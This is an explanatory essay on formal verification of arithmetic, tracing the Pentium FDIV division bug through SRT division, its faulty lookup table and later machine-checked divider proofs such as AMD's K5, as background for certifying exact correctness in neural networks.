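# What Hardware Arithmetic Verification Teaches About Certifying Algorithmic Correctness in Neural Networks

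## Background: arithmetic circuits, neural networks and proofs of correctness

The Pentium FDIV bug, named after the processor's floating-point division instruction, made early Intel Pentium processors return wrong results for a very small share of divisions. Thomas Nicely, a number theorist at Lynchburg College in Virginia, encountered it in 1994 while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. In *Pentium FDIV flaw*, Nicely (2011) recounts that the totals from a Pentium and an older 486 diverged that October, and that he traced the difference to a single operation, 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, attributes the fault to missing entries in a table inside the divider and reports that Intel had found it in its own tests in May and quietly corrected the design. At first Intel replaced chips only for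 customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and on 20 December Intel (1994) offered a new processor to any owner who asked. Intel reported a cost of $475 million before tax in its *1994 Annual Report*.

In the years that followed, chip makers increasingly used formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design gives the right result on every possible input, usually checked by computer. Its best-known success was with arithmetic units. Researchers have since begun attempting similar proofs for neural networks that perform tasks with an exact right answer, such as adding numbers or finding the largest item in a list.

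### Floating-point numbers and correct rounding

A computer keeps each number in a fixed amount of space, so it can represent only some of the real numbers. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Each number is a string of digits, called the significand, multiplied by a power of a base. In a toy decimal format with three digits, 0.1 is 1.00 × 10⁻¹ and 4,570 is 4.57 × 10³, but 4,571 cannot be represented because it needs a fourth digit. Neighbouring numbers in this format are 0.01 apart between 1 and 10, and 10 apart between 1,000 and 10,000.

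In this format, the exact result of dividing 2.00 by 3.00, 0.6666…, falls between two neighbouring representable numbers, 0.666 and 0.667. Correct rounding means returning the representable number that the chosen rounding rule gives for the exact answer. Rounding to nearest gives 0.667, and rounding toward zero gives 0.666. When the exact answer lies halfway between two neighbours, as with 1.00 + 0.005 = 1.005, the usual rule for rounding to nearest picks the one whose last digit is even, here 1.00. Once the rule is fixed, every pair of operands has exactly one right answer. Mathematicians write the rule as a function ∘, so a correctly rounded divider returns ∘(a/b) for operands a and b.

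The IEEE 754 standard made this idea a requirement in 1985. The current edition (IEEE, 2019) requires each operation to behave "as if it first produced an intermediate result correct to infinite precision" and then rounded it. This applies to addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root and the fused multiply-add, which computes ab + c with one rounding at the end. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) explains that the standard only recommends correct rounding for functions such as sine. One practical benefit of the standard is that basic operations give bit-for-bit identical results on any two machines that follow it (Goldberg, 1991, *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*).

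Flawed Pentium chips broke this rule in a way anyone could check. They returned 1.33373… for 4,195,835 / 3,145,727, but the correct quotient is 1.33382…. The result was wrong from the fifth significant digit on, in a format that holds about nineteen.

Most real formats are binary. Neural networks commonly run in float32, whose significand has 24 binary digits (about seven decimal ones), or in float16, which has 11 (about three). Because of rounding, the order of additions can also change the total. This matters a good deal for neural networks, which spend most of their time adding long lists of numbers. In the three-digit decimal format, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding 0.004 again changes nothing. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

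### Circuits, testing and proof

Chip designers usually write source code, in a language such as SystemVerilog, that describes what the chip's registers hold and how logic computes their next contents at each tick of the clock. Engineers call this description the register-transfer level, or RTL, and software derives the logic gates from it. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (2009), Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues at Intel report that the RTL for one major component of a processor is usually a few hundred thousand lines long. Most of their proofs are about an essentially gate-level model that a program compiles from this code. Separate tools check that the circuit schematics match the RTL.

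The traditional way to look for mistakes is to simulate the RTL on chosen inputs and compare the results with a reference. Arithmetic can have too many possible inputs to test them all. An instruction that takes two 80-bit floating-point operands has 2¹⁶⁰ possible operand pairs, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. A finished processor running at 2.66 GHz and testing one pair per clock cycle would need more than 10³¹ years to try every pair. Simulation before manufacture is far slower. Kaivola and colleagues put a typical simulation of the whole Core i7 at two or three cycles per second, so all the simulation done on a large server farm before the first chips arrived amounted to no more than a few minutes of running time on one real processor.

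Testers therefore start with easy cases, then try awkward corner cases, then random inputs biased toward situations that somebody thought interesting. The same Intel engineers say this works very well in practice, but it can still miss a rare fault. Intel estimated that the Pentium failed about once in nine billion random divisions, so a test of a billion would have had only about a one in ten chance of seeing a failure. Harrison (2007), in *Floating-Point Verification*, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

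A proof avoids checking each input separately by reasoning about arbitrary operands instead of particular ones. It connects two mathematical objects, a model of the system and a specification that states precisely which output is correct for each allowed input. Harrison draws this connection as the middle link of a longer chain, with the actual requirements above the specification and the actual system below the model. The proof does not cover the outer links. The specification may be wrong, or the silicon may misbehave electrically in a way that the model leaves out. Harrison still thinks machine-checked proof gives much greater confidence than traditional techniques, and he says the main obstacle to wider use is its difficulty.

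Such work produces a certificate, which is a finite, checkable record that proves a stated property of one particular circuit or network. The certificate's certified domain is the exact set of inputs that the proof covers.

### Neural networks

A neural network is also a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. In the basic kind, defined in *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, forms weighted sums of them, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function f to the results. It therefore computes f(Ax + b), where the matrix A holds the weights and b the constants. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

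Bollig gives a tiny network that finds the larger of two numbers x₁ and x₂. Its first layer computes three values,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂),

and its second layer outputs h₁ + h₂ − h₃. Since h₂ − h₃ is always just x₂, the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂. If x₁ is the larger number, this comes to x₁ − x₂ + x₂ = x₁. Otherwise the first term is zero and x₂ remains. These two cases cover every pair of real numbers, so a few lines of school algebra prove the network exact on infinitely many inputs, at least if the arithmetic is exact too.

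Bollig also gives a network of the same shape with less tidy weights, such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Calculating with the same weights gives 107.9 for 100 and 0, and 0.07 for −5 and −3, so someone who saw only the first three results could wrongly conclude that the network finds the maximum with a small error.

Networks in practical use are like the untidy one in this respect, but far larger. Nobody chooses their weights individually. A training program starts from initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on a large set of examples, stopping when the results are good enough. The weights can all be read, and the sequence of operations is as definite as a circuit's, but no accompanying document explains why the weights should produce the right answer.

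Language models add more elaborate layers and handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. In the simplest setting, which is the one that matters for proofs, the network outputs the token with the highest logit. The margin is the amount by which the correct token's logit exceeds the highest logit of any wrong token. If the correct digit scores 9.1 and the highest-scoring wrong token scores 6.0, the margin is 3.1.

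A divider must get every bit of its result right, whereas a network that picks among tokens can have internal values that are somewhat off and still give exactly the right answer, as long as the margin stays above zero.

### Tasks with an exact right answer

For many uses of neural networks, nobody can write a specification. Bollig gives the example of a classifier that sorts pictures of animals. Proving it correct would require a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who had that definition would probably not need the network. For such systems, researchers usually verify other properties instead, such as that a small change to an image does not change the label. This is useful to know, but it does not guarantee that the label is correct.

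In an algorithmic task, an exact rule determines the right answer for every input. Examples include adding two integers, computing a checksum and finding the shortest path through a road network. Such tasks have short, undisputed specifications, and they call for a stricter standard than average accuracy. An average depends on how often each input occurs, and *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) points out that people want algorithms to be general, so there may be no particular distribution of inputs to average over. The natural requirement is therefore a correct answer for every input.

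### Four kinds of guarantee

Claims that a circuit or network "works" can mean quite different things, and four of them need keeping apart.

- Exact on every input of a stated domain. This is what IEEE 754 asks of a divider. The domain may be finite, like all pairs of 80-bit operands, or infinite. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, proves a guarantee of this kind for a small language model that does arithmetic on integers of any length, provided that the conventional program which feeds it the digits is right.
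- Error below a bound. The returned value always lies within a stated distance of the true one. Designers often settle for this with sine and cosine, because deciding which way to round such a value correctly may take many more digits than the format holds. Harrison describes a proof for these two functions that has to bound every source of error along the way, from the stored approximation of π to the rounding in each operation. A bound is also the natural thing to ask of a network that outputs a real number, such as the length of a path.
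- Proved minimum accuracy over a domain. The proof shows that at least a certain share of all inputs come out right, without saying which. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four integers between 0 and 63, a task with 16,777,216 possible inputs. One of their methods proves an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average across the networks, with roughly four million times less computation than running every input. The true average was 99.92%.
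- Accuracy estimated from a sample. Somebody runs the system on some inputs and counts. Nearly all published figures for language models are of this kind.

The last kind can be mistaken for the first. Mohsenvand gave ten other language models 220 problems, consisting of sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 207. GPT-6.1 Sol's three mistakes were complete answers in the same form as its correct ones, so a user could spot them only by redoing the calculation. Even a perfect score on 220 problems would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 1.4% on problems drawn in the same way, and it would not reliably indicate the error rate on other problems.

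A proved error bound can sometimes guarantee exact answers. If the correct answers are whole numbers and the error is proved to stay below 0.5, rounding the output to the nearest whole number always gives the correct answer. Testing a sample of inputs can't guarantee this unless the sample includes the entire domain.

### What a known algorithm contributes

Engineers build a divider from an algorithm they already know, and the usual proof relies on that knowledge. According to Harrison, people typically use a theorem prover, which checks each step of a mathematical argument, to show that certain invariants hold throughout the division. An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Automatic tools then check the details of the circuit. Someone who understands long division can propose an invariant because they can say what must be true of the remainder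 after each digit. Even though Kaivola and colleagues could ask the designers, they call finding hardware invariants "something of a black art".

For most neural networks, training produced the weights, nobody wrote down an algorithm, and it isn't obvious in advance that the network follows one simple enough to state. But parts of the hardware method seem to require much less than a known algorithm. The specification of division doesn't mention how the divider works, and checking a circuit case by case requires the gates and a way to cover all the cases. The question is which parts of the method require a known algorithm and which require only the finished gates or weights.

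## The Pentium's division algorithm and its missing table entries

The Pentium's division method can be proved correct in about half a page, and the 1994 defect invalidated one step of that proof. The method is called SRT division, after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who devised it independently in the late 1950s. The 486 produced one binary digit of the quotient per clock cycle, while the Pentium worked in base 4 and so produced two.

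### Dividing with digits from −2 to 2

In school long division, only one digit is right at each step, and finding it takes a careful comparison. Base 4 needs four digits, but SRT division allows five: −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. With the extra digit, two choices are often acceptable, so the divider can pick one using approximate values of the numbers. These digits also simplify the hardware, because doubling a binary number only shifts it one place, while multiplying by 3 would take an addition.

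Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, gives the algorithm for a dividend p and divisor d that both lie between 1 and 2, since the exponents of floating-point numbers don't affect the digits. The remainder starts as p₀ = p. At each step the divider picks a digit qₖ and computes

pₖ₊₁ = 4(pₖ − qₖd).

The divider must pick a digit that preserves the invariant |pₖ| ≤ (8/3)d. The invariant holds at the start because p₀ is less than 2 and d is at least 1. To preserve it, the divider needs a digit qₖ for which |pₖ − qₖd| ≤ (2/3)d, since four times (2/3)d is (8/3)d. The digit 2 therefore works for remainders from (4/3)d to (8/3)d, the digit 1 from (1/3)d to (5/3)d, and the digit 0 from −(2/3)d to (2/3)d. The negative digits mirror the positive ones. These ranges overlap and cover every remainder from −(8/3)d to (8/3)d, so an acceptable digit always exists.

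It remains to show that the digits add up to the quotient. Rearranging the update gives pₖ/d = qₖ + (pₖ₊₁/d)/4, and using this repeatedly gives

p/d = q₀ + q₁/4 + … + qₖ₋₁/4ᵏ⁻¹ + (pₖ/d)/4ᵏ.

The proof is by induction. For k = 0 the equation is just p/d = p₀/d, and substituting the rearranged update into the last term turns the equation for k into the equation for k + 1. This works for any digits, including incorrect ones. The invariant makes the digits useful because it keeps pₖ/d between −8/3 and 8/3, so the last term shrinks towards zero. After the Pentium's 34 steps, that term is below 10⁻²⁰ in magnitude. Checking one general step therefore covers a division of any length. Machine-checked divider proofs and some certificates for neural networks use the same pattern.

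Take 1.7 ÷ 1.1, which is 1.54545…. The invariant requires every remainder to stay between −2.93 and 2.93.

| Remainder | Remainder ÷ 1.1 | Digit | Next remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.55 | 2 | 4(1.7 − 2.2) = −2.0 |
| −2.0 | −1.82 | −2 | 4(−2.0 + 2.2) = 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 1 | 4(0.8 − 1.1) = −1.2 |
| −1.2 | −1.09 | −1 | 4(−1.2 + 1.1) = −0.4 |

The four digits give 2 − 2/4 + 1/16 − 1/64 = 1.546875, which is within 0.0015 of the answer. The first digit could also have been 1. The next remainder would then have been 2.4, the next digit 2, and the remainder after that 0.8 again, because 1 + 2/4 and 2 − 2/4 both equal 1.5.

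If the first digit had been 0, the algorithm could not have reached the correct quotient, which is more than 1.5, because all the later digits together can add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3. Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (1994), a trade report written during the affair, describes the algorithm as "somewhat self-correcting", but that is true only when the chosen digit was acceptable. Edelman calls the idea that the spare digit can correct mistakes a popular misconception, since the algorithm never recovers from an invalid choice.

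### The lookup table

The Pentium found each quotient digit in a table with 2,048 entries. Four bits of the divisor selected one of 16 columns, each covering a range 1/16 wide. Seven bits of the remainder selected one of 128 rows, which ran from −8 to just under 8 in steps of 1/8. The divisor doesn't change during a division, so every lookup falls in the same column.

The divider could read the row just below the one where the remainder belonged, because it never worked out the remainder in full. Adding two long numbers is slow when a carry has to travel through many digits, as in 99999 + 1. The Pentium used a carry-save adder, which stores the carries in a second number. In decimal, 499 + 222 would become 611 with carries worth 110, which add up to the true total of 721. To find its row, the divider cut both numbers off after three binary places and added only the shortened versions. Each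 cut can lose almost 1/8, so the true remainder p and the row P satisfy P ≤ p < P + 1/4.

This happens in Edelman's worked division of 1.875 by 1. After a first digit of 2, the remainder is exactly −0.5, stored as the sum of two numbers, one slightly below 0.5 and the other slightly above −1. The divider truncates these to 0.375 and −1, which add up to −0.625, so it reads the table row for −0.625. The entry there is −1, which is also an acceptable digit for −0.5, and the division ends correctly with 2 − 1/4 + 2/16 = 1.875.

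A table entry is safe if its digit is acceptable for every remainder and divisor that can select it while the invariant holds. Given the invariant, checking the table takes 2,048 small calculations. In the column for divisors from 1.4375 up to 1.5, the remainder must stay below (8/3) × 1.5 = 4, so the highest row that matters is 3.875. A remainder in that row is more than 2.58 times any divisor in the column, so the digit must be 2. Flawed Pentiums had a 0 there and in the corresponding place in four other columns, for divisors beginning at 17/16, 20/16, 26/16 and 29/16.

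### A division that fails

Tim Coe, a chip designer at Vitesse Semiconductor, worked out much of the divider's design from a list of wrong answers that other people had posted online. As Coe recounts in *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug* (1995), he predicted that 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 would give a wrong answer. He did not own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop and tried the division in the calculator program on a display machine.

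Scaled to lie between 1 and 2, the dividend is about 1.000365 and the divisor about 1.4999995, which puts the division in the column just described. The first eight digits are 1, then −1 six times, then 2, and they are all correct. The end of the sequence looks like this:

| Digit number | Remainder | Row read | Digit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.5036 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 8 | 3.9857 | 3.75 | 2 |
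| 9 | 3.9427 | 3.875 | 0 (should be 2) |

At the eighth digit, the remainder belonged in row 3.875, and the division avoided the bad entry only because the lookup landed one row too low. At the ninth digit, the lookup landed on the bad entry, so the divider subtracted nothing. The next remainder should have been 3.77 but became 15.77. That was more than the divider could represent, so the remainder lost 16 and wrapped around to −0.23.

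The new remainder was small enough to satisfy the invariant again, so the later steps ran normally on the wrong number and the chip signaled no error. The lost 16 was worth 16/(1.5 × 4⁹), or about 0.0000407, in the scaled quotient. Undoing the scaling doubles this to 0.0000814, which is the gap between the correct quotient, 1.33382045, and the Pentium's 1.33373907. Multiplying the wrong answer by the divisor gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too low.

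The missing entries are enough to explain the failure. Ventium's *The r4 SRT divider and the FDIV bug* documents an open-source reconstruction of the divider with no special rules for particular operands. With zeros in the bad entries, it reproduces the Pentium's wrong answer. It still divides 7,654,321 by the same divisor correctly, because the error occurs only when the remainders during the division lead to a bad entry.

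### Why the failures were so rare

If all 2,048 entries were equally likely to come up at each of the 34 steps, about one division in twelve would hit a bad one. The actual rate was about one in nine billion. Edelman explains most of the difference by examining how a division could reach a bad entry.

The next row depends on the current row, the digit, and whatever carries over from the bits that the lookup ignored. Edelman finds the largest possible carry for each digit, which gives a ceiling on the next row. For the column in Coe's example, where the bad entry is in row 3.875, the ceilings are these:

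| Current row | Digit | Highest possible next row |
|---|---|---|
| −2.25, the top row for this digit | −2 | 3.75 |
| −0.75, the top row for this digit | −1 | 3.75 |
| Any row for this digit | 0 | 2.875 |
| 1.875, the top row for this digit | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3.625 | 2 | 3.75 |
| 3.75 | 2 | 3.875 |

The algorithm can reach the bad entry only from row 3.75, directly below it. Edelman calls this row the foothold and thinks its existence surprised everybody.

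Reaching the foothold is hard too. A division that reaches it from row 3.625 gets no further, because its remainder started below 3.875, and subtracting 2d and multiplying by 4 never makes the remainder larger while the invariant holds. To get further, a division must enter the foothold directly from the top row for −1 or −2, and its remainder will be just large enough only if the ignored bits produce their largest possible carry. This requires runs of ones in the same places in both halves of the remainder and in the divisor.

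Coe and the mathematician Peter Tang proved that, for an error to occur, the divisor must have ones in its fifth through tenth binary places. Edelman proves it again by filling in the bits one at a time, like a puzzle in which letters stand for digits. He also shows that the first eight base-4 digits of the quotient are always correct, which limits the error to about 0.00005 for operands between 1 and 2. Coe's division fails at the ninth digit, the earliest possible place.

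The Pentium's division errors were rare partly by luck. In *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff simulated a divider that chose at random whenever two digits were acceptable. It reached the missing entries often enough that he would have expected roughly one wrong division in a thousand. The Pentium's table instead used the larger digit in these cases, which pulled remainders away from the edge of the table. As far as Shirriff can tell, this choice was arbitrary and unrelated to the missing entries.

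### What testing could find

If a random division fails with probability r, the chance that n random divisions are all correct is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e⁻ʳⁿ. A 95% chance of at least one failure requires e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so rn must be about 3. At a rate of one failure in nine billion divisions, this takes about 27 billion tests.

A finished Pentium could run them in an afternoon. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 1995) equates nine billion divisions with 75 minutes of division time. Andreas Kaiser, one of the people whose results Coe used, calculated about 25 billion random reciprocals on his machine over a day and found 23 errors.

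Testing divisions is much slower before a chip exists, because they have to be simulated. A Pentium division took 39 clock cycles, and Kaivola and colleagues reported simulating a whole Core i7 at two or three cycles per second. At that speed, 27 billion divisions would take more than ten thousand years, although a simulation of the divider alone would run far faster. A test of 27 billion divisions would still have a 97% chance of missing a fault a hundred times rarer than this one.

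The error rate also depends heavily on which numbers people divide. Pratt took pairs of whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided one by the other. About one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million. For example, 4.999999 / 14.999999 came out as 0.333329 instead of 0.33333329. Divisors slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 can trigger the error because their binary forms contain a long run of ones. Rounding in ordinary calculations can produce such divisors.

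A tester who knows the algorithm can choose better inputs than random numbers. William Kahan, a numerical analyst at Berkeley, wrote a test program for SRT dividers that concentrates on operands at and near the boundaries between table regions. Edelman describes this as one way to catch the bug directly. It only helps if someone thinks to test the boundary where the error is.

Pratt sees a more general weakness in a common standard for thorough testing, which is to exercise every component or every line of code. Testers don't try to exercise a table entry they believe is unreachable, since no input can exercise an entry that truly is. If that belief is wrong, the tests will not reveal it. Pratt notes that random tests have a better chance because they don't depend on anyone's idea of what can happen.

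Coe ran into a similar problem while helping to write a software workaround. The workaround would check each divisor before dividing and, if it was dangerous, multiply both operands by 15/16, which leaves the quotient unchanged. The check needed an exact description of the dangerous divisors. In experiments, Coe could produce failures only with divisors that had eight consecutive ones starting at the fifth binary place. The group decided that experiments were not enough evidence for a patch that Intel would distribute to compiler vendors, and Coe and Tang then proved that a divisor needs six consecutive ones, starting at the same place, to cause a failure. Coe later constructed a failing division whose divisor had a zero in the eleventh place, which a check for eight ones would have missed.

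### Three accounts of the cause

According to an Intel white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994), the engineers generated the table numerically and then wrote a script to load it into the chip's programmable logic array, but an error in the script left out a few entries. The array is a grid of transistors that produces the table's outputs.

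Shirriff examined the array under a microscope and reconstructed the table from its transistors. He found 16 missing entries, whereas Intel had mentioned only five. The top entry was missing from every column, but eleven of these omissions were harmless because no division could reach them.

That regularity suggests a mathematical mistake. Since a lookup can land one row low, the table has to switch from digit 1 to digit 2 slightly early, and designers allow for this by lowering the latest permitted switching point by 1/8. At the top of the table, where the 2s give way to unused entries, the same adjustment is wrong because it cuts off a row that the divider may still read. This mistake would remove the entries that are missing. Pratt had already wondered about such a mistake in 1995, without seeing the inside of the chip. Shirriff suspects that Intel's "script" was the program that calculated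 the table, which would make the official account technically true but misleading. The transistors are strong evidence that the boundary was wrong, but they can't show who made the mistake or how.

Robert Colwell, the architect of the later Pentium Pro, gives a different account in his book *The Pentium Chronicles*. He says managers pressed the engineers to shrink the divider shortly before release. By his account, the engineers had a proof that a smaller table would work, and the testers trusted it and didn't test the change thoroughly, but the proof was wrong. Colwell also says the Pentium inherited its table from the 486, but Shirriff objects that the 486 divided in plain binary and had no such table. The Pentium's array also had eight unused rows, which engineers short of space could have removed first. These objections seem strong to me only against the details about the 486 and the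 need for space, so a faulty proof of some kind remains possible.

Pratt concludes that checking a proof by hand has "negative value" because it makes a machine-checked proof look unnecessary. That would fit Colwell's story, but Pratt offers no evidence that Intel's engineers had a hand-checked proof.

The Pentium had a circuit that checked this table for manufacturing defects by stepping through all the inputs and computing a checksum of the outputs. According to Shirriff, it could not detect the division bug because it compared the table with the intended values, which were wrong. Finding the mistake required checking the table against the mathematics of division.

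### The repair

Gwennap reported at the time that Intel had corrected the chip by adding a few terms to the logic array for the five missing cases. When Shirriff examined a corrected chip, he found that Intel had filled every unused entry in the table with 2. The table stores only the size of the quotient digit, and the remainder determines its sign, so the same value works at both the positive and negative ends of the table.

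With the old table, a proof of correctness had to show that no division could read one of the zeros above the boundary. That depended on long sequences of carries and ignored bits, and for five of the columns it was false. The new table needs no such proof. As long as the invariant holds, any remainder that leads to one of the top entries lies between (4/3)d and (8/3)d, where 2 is an acceptable digit, and an entry that no remainder reaches does no harm.

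The entry-by-entry check described earlier would have rejected all 16 zeros, including the 11 harmless ones, because it tests only the invariant and not the path that a division takes. Those 11 rejections would have been false alarms, but acting on them would have done no harm. Edelman warns, however, that a check of a finished table may declare a working table invalid if it doesn't account for which entries are unreachable.

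Filling the unused entries also made the circuit smaller. Each step in the jagged border between the 2s and the zeros had needed its own row of transistors, and without the border the array needed 74 rows instead of 112.

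## Proving division algorithms correct with theorem provers

The half-page proof of SRT division is about real numbers and doesn't cover the gates and wires of a chip. Proving a divider correct requires showing both that a procedure gives the right quotient and that the circuit carries out that procedure. Several groups did this in the years after the Pentium recall, most of them using theorem provers.

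### The first replies to the Pentium defect

In *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit*, Bryant (1996) showed that existing tools could have caught the missing table entries. He used binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that represent functions of bits. If the bits are tested in a fixed order and all redundancy is removed, each function has exactly one graph, so a program can check whether two circuits compute the same function by comparing their graphs. Adders and comparators have small graphs, but the graphs of multipliers and dividers grow exponentially with the length of the numbers. Bryant explains that this makes BDDs impractical for checking multipliers for numbers much longer than 16 bits, so he checked a single step of the division instead.

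Bryant's specification for the step takes a divisor d, a remainder p and the digit q that the table supplies. If −8d ≤ 3p ≤ 8d, which is the SRT invariant without fractions, then the next remainder must equal 4(p − qd) and lie in the same range. Bryant turned this condition into a second circuit, a checker that outputs 1 when the condition holds. The checker had about 4,300 gates, against 1,100 for the divider step itself, but its design was simpler and more conventional. A program then determined whether the checker output 1 for every possible input, with 70-bit words, which took about ten minutes on a workstation. The check succeeded with a correct table and failed when Bryant changed the five entries from 2 to 0.

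He also removed the table from the circuit and had the program list every digit that would be safe in each position. In the column for divisors from 1.4375 to 1.5, the only safe digit in row 3.875 is 2, and from row 4 upward any digit is safe. The Pentium's table had this boundary in the wrong place.

Bryant reconstructed the circuit from Tim Coe's model, and Edelman doubted that the method would transfer directly to the real chip. The check covers only one step, so it does not show that repeating the step produces the quotient, or that the exponent and the rounding are right. Bryant presented it as "opportunistic verification", for components that are easy to specify and likely to contain subtle errors.

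Theorem provers can handle the repetition. Clarke, German and Zhao, in *Verifying the SRT division algorithm using theorem proving techniques*, described a circuit similar to the Pentium's as a set of algebraic relations between real numbers. Their prover, Analytica, needed much less step-by-step guidance than other provers because it could do symbolic algebra. Shankar, Srivas and Rueß, in *Modular Verification of SRT Division*, proved the theory for any number base and then verified a base-4 circuit together with its lookup table. Their prover, PVS, lets the user declare what kind of value a function must return and generates a proof obligation wherever that is in doubt. For a table with blank entries, PVS requires a proof that no division can reach the blanks. This proof would have been impossible for five columns of the Pentium's table, where divisions could reach blank entries.

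A quotient still has to be rounded correctly. In *Verification of IEEE Compliant Subtractive Division Algorithms*, Miner and Leathrum connected a family of division methods, including SRT, to a formal version of the IEEE rules. The first n + 1 digits of a number, and whether any later digit is nonzero, are enough to round it to n digits. In the three-digit decimal format, the tie 1.005 rounds to 1.00, but 1.0050001 rounds to 1.01. A divider can tell these cases apart without calculating more digits, because a nonzero remainder means that nonzero digits follow.

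Miner and Leathrum also used PVS as a design tool. They edited an existing table to suit a different kind of adder, then used the failed proof obligations to find which entries to correct. Each new table took less than three hours to design and verify. Russinoff's later paper, *Computation and Formal Verification of SRT Quotient and Square Root Digit Selection*, verified general procedures that test a proposed table, find the smallest workable dimensions and generate the table.

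### The AMD K5: an exact theorem about a short program

AMD's K5 processor, sold as the AMD5K86, divided by running a short built-in program made up of floating-point additions, subtractions and multiplications. Its quotient digits were themselves floating-point numbers, whose positions depended on the data. The usual theory of SRT division didn't cover this, so it was an open question whether the results were always correctly rounded. Thomas Lynch, who designed the algorithm, worked with J Strother Moore and Matt Kaufmann to settle the question in ACL2, a theorem prover based on the programming language Lisp. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, state the theorem as an equation:

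divide(p, d, mode) = round(p/d, mode).

The left side of the equation is the output of the chip's program, and the right side is the exact fraction p/d, rounded once. The equation holds for every rounding mode and for all 15,64 floating-point numbers p and d, where d is not zero. A 15,64 number has a 15-bit exponent and a significand of up to 64 bits. The mode specifies one of six rounding styles, the target format, and how to handle results too small for that format.

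The program has 32 lines. The first six calculate an approximation to 1/d. A table with 128 entries supplies a rough value s, and two rounds of the Newton–Raphson method improve it by replacing s with s(2 − sd). If s is (1/d)(1 + ε), where ε is the relative error, then the new value is

(1/d)(1 + ε)(1 − ε) = (1/d)(1 − ε²).

Each round therefore squares the error. The table's error is below 3/512, or about 0.6%, so two rounds would reduce it to less than about 1.2 parts in a billion if the arithmetic were exact.

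The next 23 lines produce four quotient digits of up to 24 bits each. To get a digit, the program multiplies the current remainder by the approximate reciprocal and rounds the product. It then subtracts the digit times d to get the next remainder. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1996), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel*, illustrate this in decimal by dividing 430 by 12, with 0.083 as the reciprocal and digits of two significant figures, rounded away from zero:

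| Remainder | Remainder × 0.083 | Quotient digit | Next remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 35.69 | 36 | −2 |
| −2 | −0.166 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.00332 | 0.0034 | −0.0008 |
| −0.0008 | −0.0000664 | −0.000067 | 0.000004 |

The first digit is too large, so the second is negative to correct it. The digits add up to 35.833333, and the exact answer is 35.8333…. The last three lines of the program add the digits, starting with the smallest, and round the total as the user requested.

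The proof follows the same order as the program. It first shows that the reciprocal has a relative error below 2⁻²⁸, including all intermediate rounding. This step requires the table to be accurate for every divisor, and each entry serves a range of divisors. Moore and colleagues proved that checking an entry at the two ends of its range is enough, because the product of the divisor and the entry changes steadily in between. ACL2 then evaluated this condition for all 128 entries in about a hundredth of a second.

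The proof next shows that the remainders are exact. A full product of a digit and d would be too long for the multiplier, so the program splits d into two halves and subtracts the two products separately. So much cancels in the subtraction that the result always fits in 64 bits. It follows, with no approximation, that

p/d = q₀ + q₁ + q₂ + p₃/d,

where p₃ is the remainder after three digits. The program doesn't know p₃/d exactly, and it uses a fourth digit, q₃, in its place.

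The hardest part concerns rounding when the program adds the digits, because rounding twice can give a wrong answer. For example, 1.0149 should round to 1.01 in the three-digit format, but rounding it to four digits first gives 1.015, a tie that then rounds to 1.02. The K5 avoids this with "sticky" rounding, which sets the last bit it keeps to 1 whenever it discards something. If the intermediate result has at least two more bits than the final format, that 1 prevents it from being mistaken for a tie or an exact result. Moore and colleagues proved that sticky rounding at the intermediate additions never changes the final answer, provided the numbers being added are far enough apart in size. They also proved that the digits meet this condition, since the exponent of each nonzero digit is at least 23 lower than that of the digit before it.

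This is also why an approximate fourth digit is good enough. Both q₃ and p₃/d are too small to reach the last place of q₂, and they have the same sign. Sticky rounding depends only on whether the amount below that place is nonzero and on its sign, so using q₃ instead of p₃/d gives the same result.

Moore and colleagues first proved all this for arbitrary fractions, with no limit on exponents. They then proved that, for actual operands, every intermediate result fits in the register the chip provides for it. The proofs relied on a library of hundreds of lemmas, many of which specialists had taken for granted. Moore calls these "floating-point folklore" in *AMD5k86 Floating-Point Division*, a short summary of the project.

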